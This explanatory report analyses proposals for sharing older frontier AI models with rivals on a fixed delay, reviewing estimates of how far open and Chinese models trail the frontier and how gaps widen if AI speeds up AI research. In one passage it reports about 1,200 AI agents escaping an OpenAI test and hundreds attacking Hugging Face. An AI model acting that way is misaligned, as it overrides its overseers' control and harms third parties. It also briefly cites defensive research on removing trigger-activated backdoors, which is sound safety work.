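# Sharing older AI models on a fixed delay to limit how far rivals fall behind

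## What does it mean to share older AI models on a fixed delay?

Fixed-lag sharing is a proposed arrangement between competitors in artificial intelligence (AI). The sharer, a company or state that is ahead, hands over or publishes each of its models a set time after that model was the best in existence. The recipient, a competitor that is behind, then knows roughly how far behind it will be next year and the year after. Knowing that the gap is limited is meant to give the recipient less reason to cut corners on safety, or to steal, than it would have if it feared falling behind without limit.

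The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build many of them and mostly keep them closed. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen, publish models for anyone to download.

### What a recipient would hold

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model handles language, code or images well. The weights are stored in a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough computer chips can run the model, study it and retrain it for other purposes. Most leading companies keep the files to themselves and sell access to the model instead. Customers send questions over the internet to the company's servers, which run the model and send back the answers. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments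 diverge*, compares this with renting a car whose engine the driver may not inspect.

A developer that shares a model over a connection can end access at any moment. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models because OpenAI staff had been using Anthropic's coding tool in the run-up to the launch of GPT-5. A competitor with the weights on its own machines can't be cut off this way, but the sharer can never take the weights back. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued against open weights because a developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse after release. The recipient therefore wants the files, which it would keep after a dispute, while the sharer would rather offer a connection that it can cut.

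A developer that can only query a model over a connection can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

### Four choices in any offer

The sharer can either give the weights to only one named party, usually a government (a targeted transfer), or publish them for anyone to download (an open-weight release).

The sharer also has to decide what to share. The weights alone give the recipient a working model as of a certain date. Sharing the training code, data and methods would give away much more, because they would show the recipient how to build the next model. Brookings, the Washington think tank, describes a spectrum from closed models to open-source models, whose makers disclose the training data, code and weights. Releasing only the weights falls somewhere between. The sharer could also provide less than that, such as a reduced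 copy of the model.

The delay is probably harder to define than it looks. The parties can count it in months or in generations. A generation is, loosely, a model that its maker presents as the successor to an earlier one, and no standard determines which releases qualify. A company that sells GPT-5 and later GPT-5.6 can call the step between them a new generation or a refinement, whichever suits it. The time between generations also changes. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports Amodei's view that using AI to build better AI has begun to shorten it. If a sharer promises its models two generations late, the recipient waits two years when a new generation arrives every year, but only eight months when one arrives every four months. With a delay of two calendar years, the recipient is two generations behind at the slower pace and six at the faster one.

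A sharing agreement must also define when the delay starts. Developers use models internally before selling them, and never sell some of them. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to Holland & Knight, roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model. If the delay were counted from public release, it would not start for a model like that until OpenAI chose to release it.

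The time lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now, while the capability gap is the difference between them on some measure of ability at one date. The existing lag is how far behind a rival is without any offer, given its own research, copying and published work. A promise to share models after twelve months sets only the offered lag, which is the delay written into the agreement. The effective lag is what remains after the recipient has improved the model it was given, and it may be shorter than the offered lag.

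Finally, the sharer may ask for nothing in return, or it may ask the recipient to stop some line of research or accept inspections. A government could instead reward the sharer with a legal favor, or require the release by law.

### The case for it and the doubt about it

A rival that trails today has to guess how far ahead the leader is, since the leader's best models may still be in-house, and whether the gap will grow. If AI systems speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become impossible to close. An offer to share models after a year limits the gap to a year. By next October, the rival can count on having what the leader has this October, even if its own laboratories make no progress. The offer works much like insurance, since most of its value comes if the rival falls far behind. A rival less than a year behind gains little unless it slips further. The leader still keeps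 a lead, and chooses its length by setting the delay.

On the day of signing, the sharer can hand over only models it has already trained. The recipient also needs reassurance about models that do not exist yet, such as a 2028 model due in 2029. If the sharer is far ahead by then, it would lose something by keeping the promise and may lose very little by breaking it. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise fails to reassure because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. A common remedy elsewhere is escrow, in which one party leaves something with a third party that must hand it over when a stated condition is met. But a third party cannot hold a model's weights until somebody has trained the model.

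### The nearest actual proposals

Few authors have proposed the full scheme, in which a leader gives a rival its complete older models on a fixed schedule to steady the competition between them. The closest proposals each include some parts of it, mostly for other purposes. One can order them by delay, starting with the current practice of the closed American labs, which have no obligation to release their models to anyone.

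The closest idea in spirit is a two-sentence suggestion in Stafford and Trager (2022), *The IAEA Solution*. The paper takes as its model the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states with nuclear weapons help other states with civilian nuclear technology, and those states forgo the weapons. (The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, helps to pass on the technical knowledge.) Stafford and Trager model a leader that shares its less advanced discoveries with a laggard, which stays out of the race in return. Their model counts knowledge in units, but real research does not come in units, so they suggest that the leader might hand over "all research product up to a certain date" or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. They add that other methods may be preferable. The first option would give a rival research up to a set date in return for restraint, and "all research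 product" would presumably include methods as well as models.

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer center their October 2026 proposal, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, on a release schedule. The leading American labs want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbor, a legal shield that would let them cooperate against Chinese theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, any lab that claims the shield would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. Gupta, Fuller and Speer object partly because American open releases are now voluntary and one-off, so developers cannot plan around them. They write that the leading labs do not open even their older models, in part because they fear distillation. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent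 of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, against 36.5 percent for American ones.

The three authors want American models to win users away from Chinese ones, which is nearly the opposite of reassuring a rival. But published weights are available to everyone, so Chinese labs could download them the same day. As a side effect, the trade would offer models to the rival on a schedule.

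The safety test complicates this, because a release that has to wait for an evaluation has no certain date, and a rival that plans around the date has to trust the evaluators. Gupta, Fuller and Speer themselves describe the target as narrow, because a release must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the labs' intellectual property. Other proposals tie release to safety rather than to a calendar. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and on the risks of the setting. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which the AI company Thinking Machines describes its own approach, favors staged releases and stresses that a release is irreversible. Under rules like these, a recipient gets a model when somebody judges it safe, which could happen soon or not at all.

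Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a much shorter delay for much smaller models. They want regulators to require every lab that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months of deployment. The lab would train the analog on the same data and then distill the large model into it. The analog would have between 0.5 and 5 percent of the large model's parameters (the individual weights), so a model with a trillion parameters would yield an analog of 5 to 50 billion. The lab would publish the weights under a permissive license, along with a general description of the training data and the training scripts or equivalent documentation. *Position* puts the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, or about 0.1 percent of a frontier model's training budget. Release would be voluntary in the first year and compulsory after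 that, and labs that failed to comply would face fines or a temporary suspension of future releases.

The analog is meant to let outsiders do safety research. If a method for removing dangerous behavior works on the analog and carries over to the large model, outsiders can help without access to the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment by Oozeer and colleagues on a hidden "backdoor", a bad behavior that a trigger phrase sets off. The experimenters learned a correction on a model with half a billion parameters and translated it to models with 1.5 and 3 billion, where it cut the trigger rate from about 100 percent to under 5 percent. All of these models are tiny by frontier standards, and Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviors of the largest models might not show up in an analog. A more basic problem is that they want the analog to be too weak to replace the original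 commercially, so it would offer little comfort to a rival state that fears falling behind.

A proposed rule called internal model transparency would set the delay to zero. A lab that starts using a new model internally would also have to serve it to researchers at other labs. The rule is aimed at the race to automate AI research, in which the lab with the best AI research assistant can use it to build a better one and pull away. If competitors can use the same assistant, much of that advantage disappears, and some of them may let another lab pay to develop it and spend their own money on data or other parts of training. Researchers at other labs would use the model through a server and would never hold the weights. Enforcement could be fairly light, since an inspector mainly has to check that outside researchers can reach the same model as the lab's own staff. But a lab could serve a weakened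 version or charge an absurd price. The rule would also probably speed up AI progress overall in the short term, because it would bring lagging firms back into the race. That objection also applies to fixed-lag sharing, but it weakens as the delay gets longer.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, includes the most sweeping version in its Plan A, which it presents as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI and delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists slower research, more transparency from the labs and a wider spread of power among companies and countries as the means. The core of the plan is total research transparency. Roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, such as training code or model designs, and run any experiment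 that any researcher can run. This is meant to let each side notice what the other is doing and object to it.

Plan A does not release model weights, even to researchers. It also bans further advanced open-weight models, as the critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work without the ban.

| Proposal | Who receives | What they get | Delay | Price or legal basis |
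|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | The lagging state | All research up to a date | Left open | The laggard stays out of the race |
| Manhattan Institute | Everyone | Weights of capable models | A predictable schedule, after risk tests | Antitrust protection for the lab |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Everyone | Weights of a model 0.5–5% of the size | 1–3 months after deployment | Legal requirement |
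| Internal model transparency | Researchers at rival labs | Access through servers | None | Legal requirement |
| Plan A | Everyone | Research and experiments, without the weights | None | US–China agreement |

Among the proposals that state a delay, those with short delays offer something smaller or less permanent. Outsiders would get a small copy of the model after three months, or immediate access to a server or to the research itself. Only the Manhattan Institute proposal would clearly release the weights of models strong enough to compete, and it requires a risk test before every release. A full fixed-lag offer would permanently give such weights to the party the sharer least wants to strengthen, on a date the sharer cannot change. That may be why so few people have proposed one.

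## How far behind are rivals already, and what would an offer add?

Offering older models gives a rival new capability only if the delay is shorter than the rival's existing lag. Suppose a rival trails by seven months and the leader promises to share each model after twelve. By the time a model arrives, the rival has had something equally good for five months. If the leader promised its models after four months instead, the rival would gain three months. The gain is the existing lag minus the delay, or zero if that is negative.

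How much an offer is worth depends mostly on how far behind the rival already is. Estimates of that gap from 2026 range from about two to eight months, and differences in method explain much of the spread.

### Measurements of the existing lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average gap in score was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval: 7 to 11). In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

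"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times on random resamples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. If Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) prints Epoch's two averages side by side as "8 points, about four months", but the two don't match. Epoch says the best score grows by 14 to 15 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take 6.4 to 6.9 months. Epoch also likens the 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched more than eight months apart. The averages differ because the point gap compares scores directly, while the four-month figure counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. The estimate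 of six to seven months is probably better for judging an offer, since a recipient would get the older model itself and not something that might be about as good.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, also made its own estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. Mozilla estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. When closed models manage twelve-hour tasks, open ones manage tasks of about seven hours.

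In the same fit, open models double every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, which seems unlikely while open-model developers learn so much from closed models. Mozilla calls the computation a simplified reproduction. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla advocates open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

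The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models from the first nine months of 2025, so the gap had shrunk on its tests.

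The longest recent estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The DeepSeek model performed much like GPT-5 from August 2025 on CAISI's benchmarks, but looked about level with American models only two months old on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported.

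The choice of test therefore changed the same model's estimated lag by six months. On problems from a high-school mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not use the results to pick tests that made the Chinese model look weak. Epoch has also noticed that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones.

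CAISI found a shorter lag two months later. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, about six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which is a four-month lag, the same as AISI found on short tasks.

Hugging Face's autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds et al., 2026), gives a lower range. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), the leading open models reach similar scores two to five months after the closed ones on a composite ranking called AI World. On one test of web page design, GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5, a closed model with a list price about eleven times as high. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, which it hosts, but Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a similar lag for the best of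 them. On December 3, 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the American open model Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

Most of these figures compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily, because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. When Epoch AI compared the two countries directly, it found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

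| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general index | Long-run average | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | April 2026 | 8 |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 |
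| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | July 2026 | 6 overall, 4 for hacking |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Reynolds | Open and closed models, composite ranking | November 2026 | 2–5 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | December 2026 | 3 |

The lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows by a day every day until a new open model comes out, and then drops at once. Most figures for a single model are from launch day, so they will usually be lower than an average over several months, like Epoch's.

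All of these estimates date the leader's models by public release or something close to it. They leave out any months of internal use beforehand, so the true lag is probably somewhat longer.

### How far behind would China be on its own?

Chinese developers got where they are partly by learning from American ones. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that China trails by 6 to 7 months and would trail by 13 to 14 if it couldn't follow American work so closely. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way racing cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader.

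ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation. It starts from Epoch's average lag of seven months and adds the time China gains through distillation, a figure it takes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP calculates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, IFP reckons that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about half of that, or 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the lag that Epoch observes.

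Estimates of the lead depend mostly on how computing power is converted into months. Researchers usually assume that each doubling of computing power is worth about the same number of months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so IFP's 13 months works out at 3.25 months per doubling. But the AI Futures Project, which expects China to stay only three to six months behind, uses a fivefold American advantage, which would be worth about seven and a half months at IFP's rate. The AI Futures Project compares whole countries, whose chips are spread over many companies and uses, while IFP compares the top labs. It isn't obvious which ratio better predicts the lead, and this matters because a twelve-month offer could help China only if it would otherwise be more than twelve months behind.

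Distillation is the only channel with a numerical estimate, and IFP calibrated that estimate on sparse evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model. Distillation may also be getting harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers, and Anthropic has early evidence that its safeguards cut the data distillers can harvest by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning protects programming skills less, because customers can still see the code a model writes and most of the steps it takes. A Chinese lab can run that code, keep what works and train on it.

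ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, since a follower also saves money by waiting. American labs pay high prices for new training data and for practice environments in which a model attempts tasks and is scored. Months later, suppliers often sell the same material more widely and for far less, so a lab that waits can spend the difference on something else. This is plausible, but ChinaTalk supports it with a thought experiment about two identical labs and does not measure the saving.

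Followers can also use methods that American labs have already shown to work, read those labs' blog posts, hear about new techniques from people in the field, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk does not estimate the effect of any of these in months, and no export rule is likely to stop researchers from reading a blog. A complete end to drafting is therefore better understood as a theoretical limit than as a policy option.

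Chinese labs also get access to American chips through smuggling and foreign cloud providers. IFP's 16-fold ratio already includes the computing power they rent abroad. If Washington cut that off, both the ratio and the expected lead would rise. Anthropic has claimed that action against both chip loopholes and distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company wants both policies and competes with the labs they would hurt, so it has a stake in this estimate, though its range overlaps with ChinaTalk's.

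ChinaTalk is unconvinced that Chinese labs keep up by using their chips more cleverly. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch, who argues that labs short of computing power have little reason to find better methods faster than labs with plenty. American labs can run more experiments, and they can also copy Chinese inventions.

### What a twelve-month offer would add

A promise to share models after twelve months would give China nothing today, because every current estimate of its lag, including CAISI's, is below twelve months. If drafting stopped completely, the offer would give China one or two months if ChinaTalk's figures are right, but still nothing if the fivefold ratio is more accurate.

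How much an offer adds depends slightly on when the delay starts. ChinaTalk includes a personal estimate that models held back by labs add two months to the American lead, but its headline figure leaves them out. With those two months included, China would trail by about nine months now, measured from the day a lab finishes a model, and by 15 or 16 without drafting. An offer with a twelve-month delay from that day would still add nothing now, but would add three or four months without drafting. If the delay ran from public release, the models would arrive two months later, and the gain without drafting would shrink to one or two months.

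With a six-month delay, China would gain at most a month today, but seven or eight months if drafting ended. With a three-month delay, it would gain three or four months immediately. To improve the rival's position now, the sharer would have to give up much of its present lead, which a twelve-month delay would leave intact.

Models that score about the same on a general index may differ widely on particular tasks. Mozilla lists a test of finding several facts in a very long text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent on it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is two months newer, scored 41 percent. A year-old American model could still be useful to a Chinese lab for tasks like that. No one seems to have measured how many such tasks there are.

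A twelve-month offer would add little to the capability available to states without a frontier developer, as long as Chinese developers keep releasing open models that are close to the frontier. Although a year-old American model would be far better than anything these states could build, they can already download Chinese models that are only three to eight months behind.

An offer to share older models would add a choice of supplier. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the strongest open models in Mozilla's assessment are overwhelmingly Chinese, with the French company Mistral further down. A government that doesn't want to depend on Chinese software, or fears that Chinese companies will stop publishing, might value an assured American source even if its models are older. That advantage shrinks as American open models improve,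 and Raschka's figure already puts one of them, Amazon Ergo, about six months behind.

Such a government would also need the hardware to run the models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's recommended setup uses 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scores about ten points lower than Kimi K3 on the index Mozilla uses. Older American frontier models may well need as much hardware, in which case a poorer state would be limited more by its supply of chips than by its access to models.

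### Insurance for a rival that is already close

A twelve-month offer could still be worth something to China, because the lag may not stay at seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes the usual backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Every measurement above is of the backward-looking gap. A rival deciding whether to race presumably cares about the forward-looking gap, which nobody can observe, and a credible offer would cap it.

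When the leader makes a sudden jump, a rival's backward lag (the time since the leader was at the rival's current level) can differ from the time the rival needs to catch up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60. Z.ai's 3.4-month lag can't be used to tell how long it would need to get from 51 to 60.

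Hacking is a starker example. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in its records, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Moonshot's new model with the leading American models on 41 software flaws. The most capable American models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that let the attacker run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 did this with none. It did beat GLM-5.2 on the test overall, so rivals were improving, but Kimi K3 still failed at the most dangerous step.

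An offer to share models after twelve months would insure rivals against falling further behind than that. Suppose Chinese planners see an 80 percent chance that their lag stays at seven months and a 20 percent chance that it grows to 24, the top of Anthropic's range. The offer would gain them nothing in the first case and twelve months in the second, an average of 2.4 months. These odds are invented, but whatever the odds, the offer cuts the worst case from 24 months to 12, which may matter more to a government than the average gain.

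Epoch's record suggests that a much longer lag is plausible. The Chinese lag was 14 months at its widest, when an offer to share models after 12 months would have shortened it by two months. The lag could grow again if Washington closed the channels described above, or if AI began to speed up AI research and the leader benefited first.

American labs have some control over the gap, because they can make distillation harder or keep new models in-house for longer, which leaves Chinese labs with less to copy. An offer to share older models would therefore insure China partly against the American side's own decisions. That makes the insurance more relevant to China, but it also worsens the commitment problem.

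A rival also has to think it needs the insurance. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was about two months behind, and Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two Claude models that were newer than the one CAISI matched it to in hacking. Companies have commercial reasons to present their models this way, and their governments may know the gap is larger. But officials who believe these claims would see little reason to give anything up for a guarantee of being at most twelve months behind.

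## Does a fixed delay keep the capability gap fixed?

A promise to share models after twelve months fixes the age of the model that the recipient gets. The capability gap between that model and the leader's newest one depends on how far the leader advanced in those twelve months. If the leader advances twice as far this year as last year, the gap doubles, even though the delay is still twelve months.

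To make this exact, let C(t) be the leader's capability at time t and L the delay. If the recipient uses the shared model as it arrives and has nothing better of its own, the gap is

G(t) = C(t) − C(t − L)

Suppose capability rises in a straight line, by p points a month. The gap is then p × L at every date, and a fixed delay does fix it. If the pace varies, the gap changes at a rate equal to the leader's pace today minus its pace one delay ago. It therefore widens whenever the leader moves faster than it did L months earlier, and narrows when the leader slows down. Only a straight line keeps the gap constant whatever delay the parties choose. (For one particular delay, a staircase whose pattern repeats exactly once per delay would also work, but no lab releases models that regularly.)

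Whether capability has grown in a straight line depends on the scale.

### Two scales for the same history

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost linearly, according to Epoch AI. If that trend holds, a 12-month delay keeps the gap at 14 to 15 points, based on the pace given earlier.

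It has not always held. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models can be used to calculate the gap a 12-month delay would have left at different dates. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the best model of a year earlier was GPT-4, about 4 points behind. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the best year-old model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 points behind. In June 2026, with Claude Fable 5 in the lead, the gap was about 15 points. With the same delay throughout, a recipient's gap would have grown fivefold in fourteen months and then shrunk by a quarter.

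METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time, and this horizon grows exponentially. If it doubles every d months, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/d) times that of a model L months older. Mozilla used the same formula, with d = 5.5, to convert the lag it had estimated into a ratio of task lengths.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, d. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four months on the chart that METR replaced in November 2026.

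| Doubling time | Ratio with a 6-month delay | Ratio with a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 131 days | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 17 |

If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles at a constant rate, a fixed delay keeps the ratio between the leader's and the recipient's task lengths constant, but the difference in hours grows. With a four-month doubling time and a 12-month delay, a recipient can handle 2-hour tasks when the leader can handle 16-hour tasks, a difference of 14 hours. A year later, the recipient can handle 16-hour tasks and the leader 128-hour tasks, a difference of 112 hours.

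The same gap between two models can be steady on the index and growing when measured by time horizon. When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. A year's progress of 14 to 15 points is then about three doublings, or a factor of 8, which agrees with a doubling time of four months. Because each 5-point step multiplies task length by about the same amount, a gap that is constant in points is constant as a ratio of task lengths but keeps widening in hours.

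The conversion from index points to task length is rough. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. The newer model scores 8.2 points higher on Epoch's index, which should correspond to tasks about 3 times as long. METR measured 60 minutes for the older model and 320 minutes for the newer one, which is 5.3 times as long.

### Which scale matters for security?

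A government worried about a rival's AI probably wants to know whether the rival can do something harmful that its own systems can't stop, and a general score is a poor guide to that. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about 5 points below the record on Epoch's index when it came out in July 2026. But in a British and American hacking test that month, it failed completely at the most dangerous step, which the best American models often managed. A 5-point gap can therefore be harmless or very serious, depending on whether the stronger model has a dangerous ability that the weaker one lacks.

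Whatever scale is used to measure capability, a fixed delay guarantees that the recipient gains each of the leader's abilities, dangerous or not, no more than L months after the leader does. The security question is how much the leader could do with an ability in that time. A year's head start in designing aircraft might matter little, because aircraft take many years to build. It could matter a great deal for breaking into computer networks, since the leader could use the ability at once and the recipient would have no equally good model to find and repair flaws in its own networks.

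The difference in hours, or in whatever the models can produce, may matter more as capability grows. If the leader's AI can do in a month what used to take a year, the leader can do much more during a twelve-month delay than it could before. A recipient that felt safe with a year's delay in 2026 would have good reason to want a shorter one later, even if the gap on Epoch's index had not changed.

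### If AI speeds up AI research

AI capability would depart most from a straight line if AI systems did much of AI research, because each better model would help build the next one sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper on treaties to pause AI, includes a simple model of such a period. Its capability index, F, runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

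The leader divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and puts half of it into capability research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the computing power only doubles the pace, and growth in computing power by itself doubles the pace once a year. Better models add to that. With the same computing power, research at F = 1 goes ten times as fast as at F = 0. Together these assumptions give

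dF/dt = b × e^(rF) × e^(gt)

where t is in months and b = 0.012348 is the pace at the start. The term e^(rF), with r = ln 10, is the boost from better models, and e^(gt), with g = (ln 2)/12, is the boost from more computing power.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by e^(rF) and integrate from F = 0 at t = 0. That gives (1 − e^(−rF))/r = b(e^(gt) − 1)/g, and rearranging it gives

F(t) = −(1/r) × ln(1 − rb(e^(gt) − 1)/g)

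The formula puts the leader at 0.49 in month 15 and 1.00 in month 18, which matches Gan's description of a leader that is halfway after about 15 months. The table shows this path with a six-month delay, and how short the delay would have to be to hold the gap at 0.10.

| Month | Leader's newest model | Model six months old | Gap | Delay that keeps the gap at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.099 | 6 months |
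| 12 | 0.294 | 0.099 | 0.195 | 2.5 months |
| 15 | 0.493 | 0.178 | 0.315 | 1.3 months |
| 18 | 1.000 | 0.294 | 0.706 | 10 days |

With the same six-month delay, the gap is about 0.10 at month 6, 0.20 at month 12 and 0.71 at month 18. Each 0.1 on the index makes research about 1.26 times as fast, so a recipient with as much computing power as the leader would do AI research at about four-fifths of the leader's speed at month 6 and one-fifth at month 18.

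A 12-month delay would be much worse. When the leader's AI surpassed human scientists, the recipient would have the model from month 6, which is barely past automating machine-learning engineering. It would get the better model a year later, but that would not help much if the leader could do something decisive with such AI in less than a year.

These numbers, which Gan calls a scenario, illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. The 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, while the tenfold boost and the diminishing returns are assumptions. The last few months are the least reliable, since the pace at month 18 is 28 times the pace at the start and, taken literally, the formula would reach infinity in month 19. Gan stops it at F = 1, but a shortage of chips or slow experiments might well slow progress before then.

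The pattern does hold in a slower takeoff, however. With the same equations but a starting pace low enough that F takes 36 months to reach 1, a six-month delay still leaves a gap of 0.60 at the end. Holding the gap at 0.10 would then require a delay of about thirteen days. The schedule depends more on how strongly better models speed up research than on how long the whole process takes.

### Is progress already speeding up?

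Progress sped up once in 2024, at least on tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration on its index to April and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon to October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then compared eight kinds of curve on four measures, testing how well each predicted results that were not used to fit it. On three measures, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep.

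The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs have not trained their models much for that setting. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where labs can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. The report does not claim that other skills sped up as much.

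A single jump in 2024 would be fairly easy to handle in a sharing agreement, because the gap would widen for the length of one delay and then settle at a new level, as it roughly did on Epoch's index. Gan's scenario requires a pace that keeps rising, and the best evidence of that comes from inside one company. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to data on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

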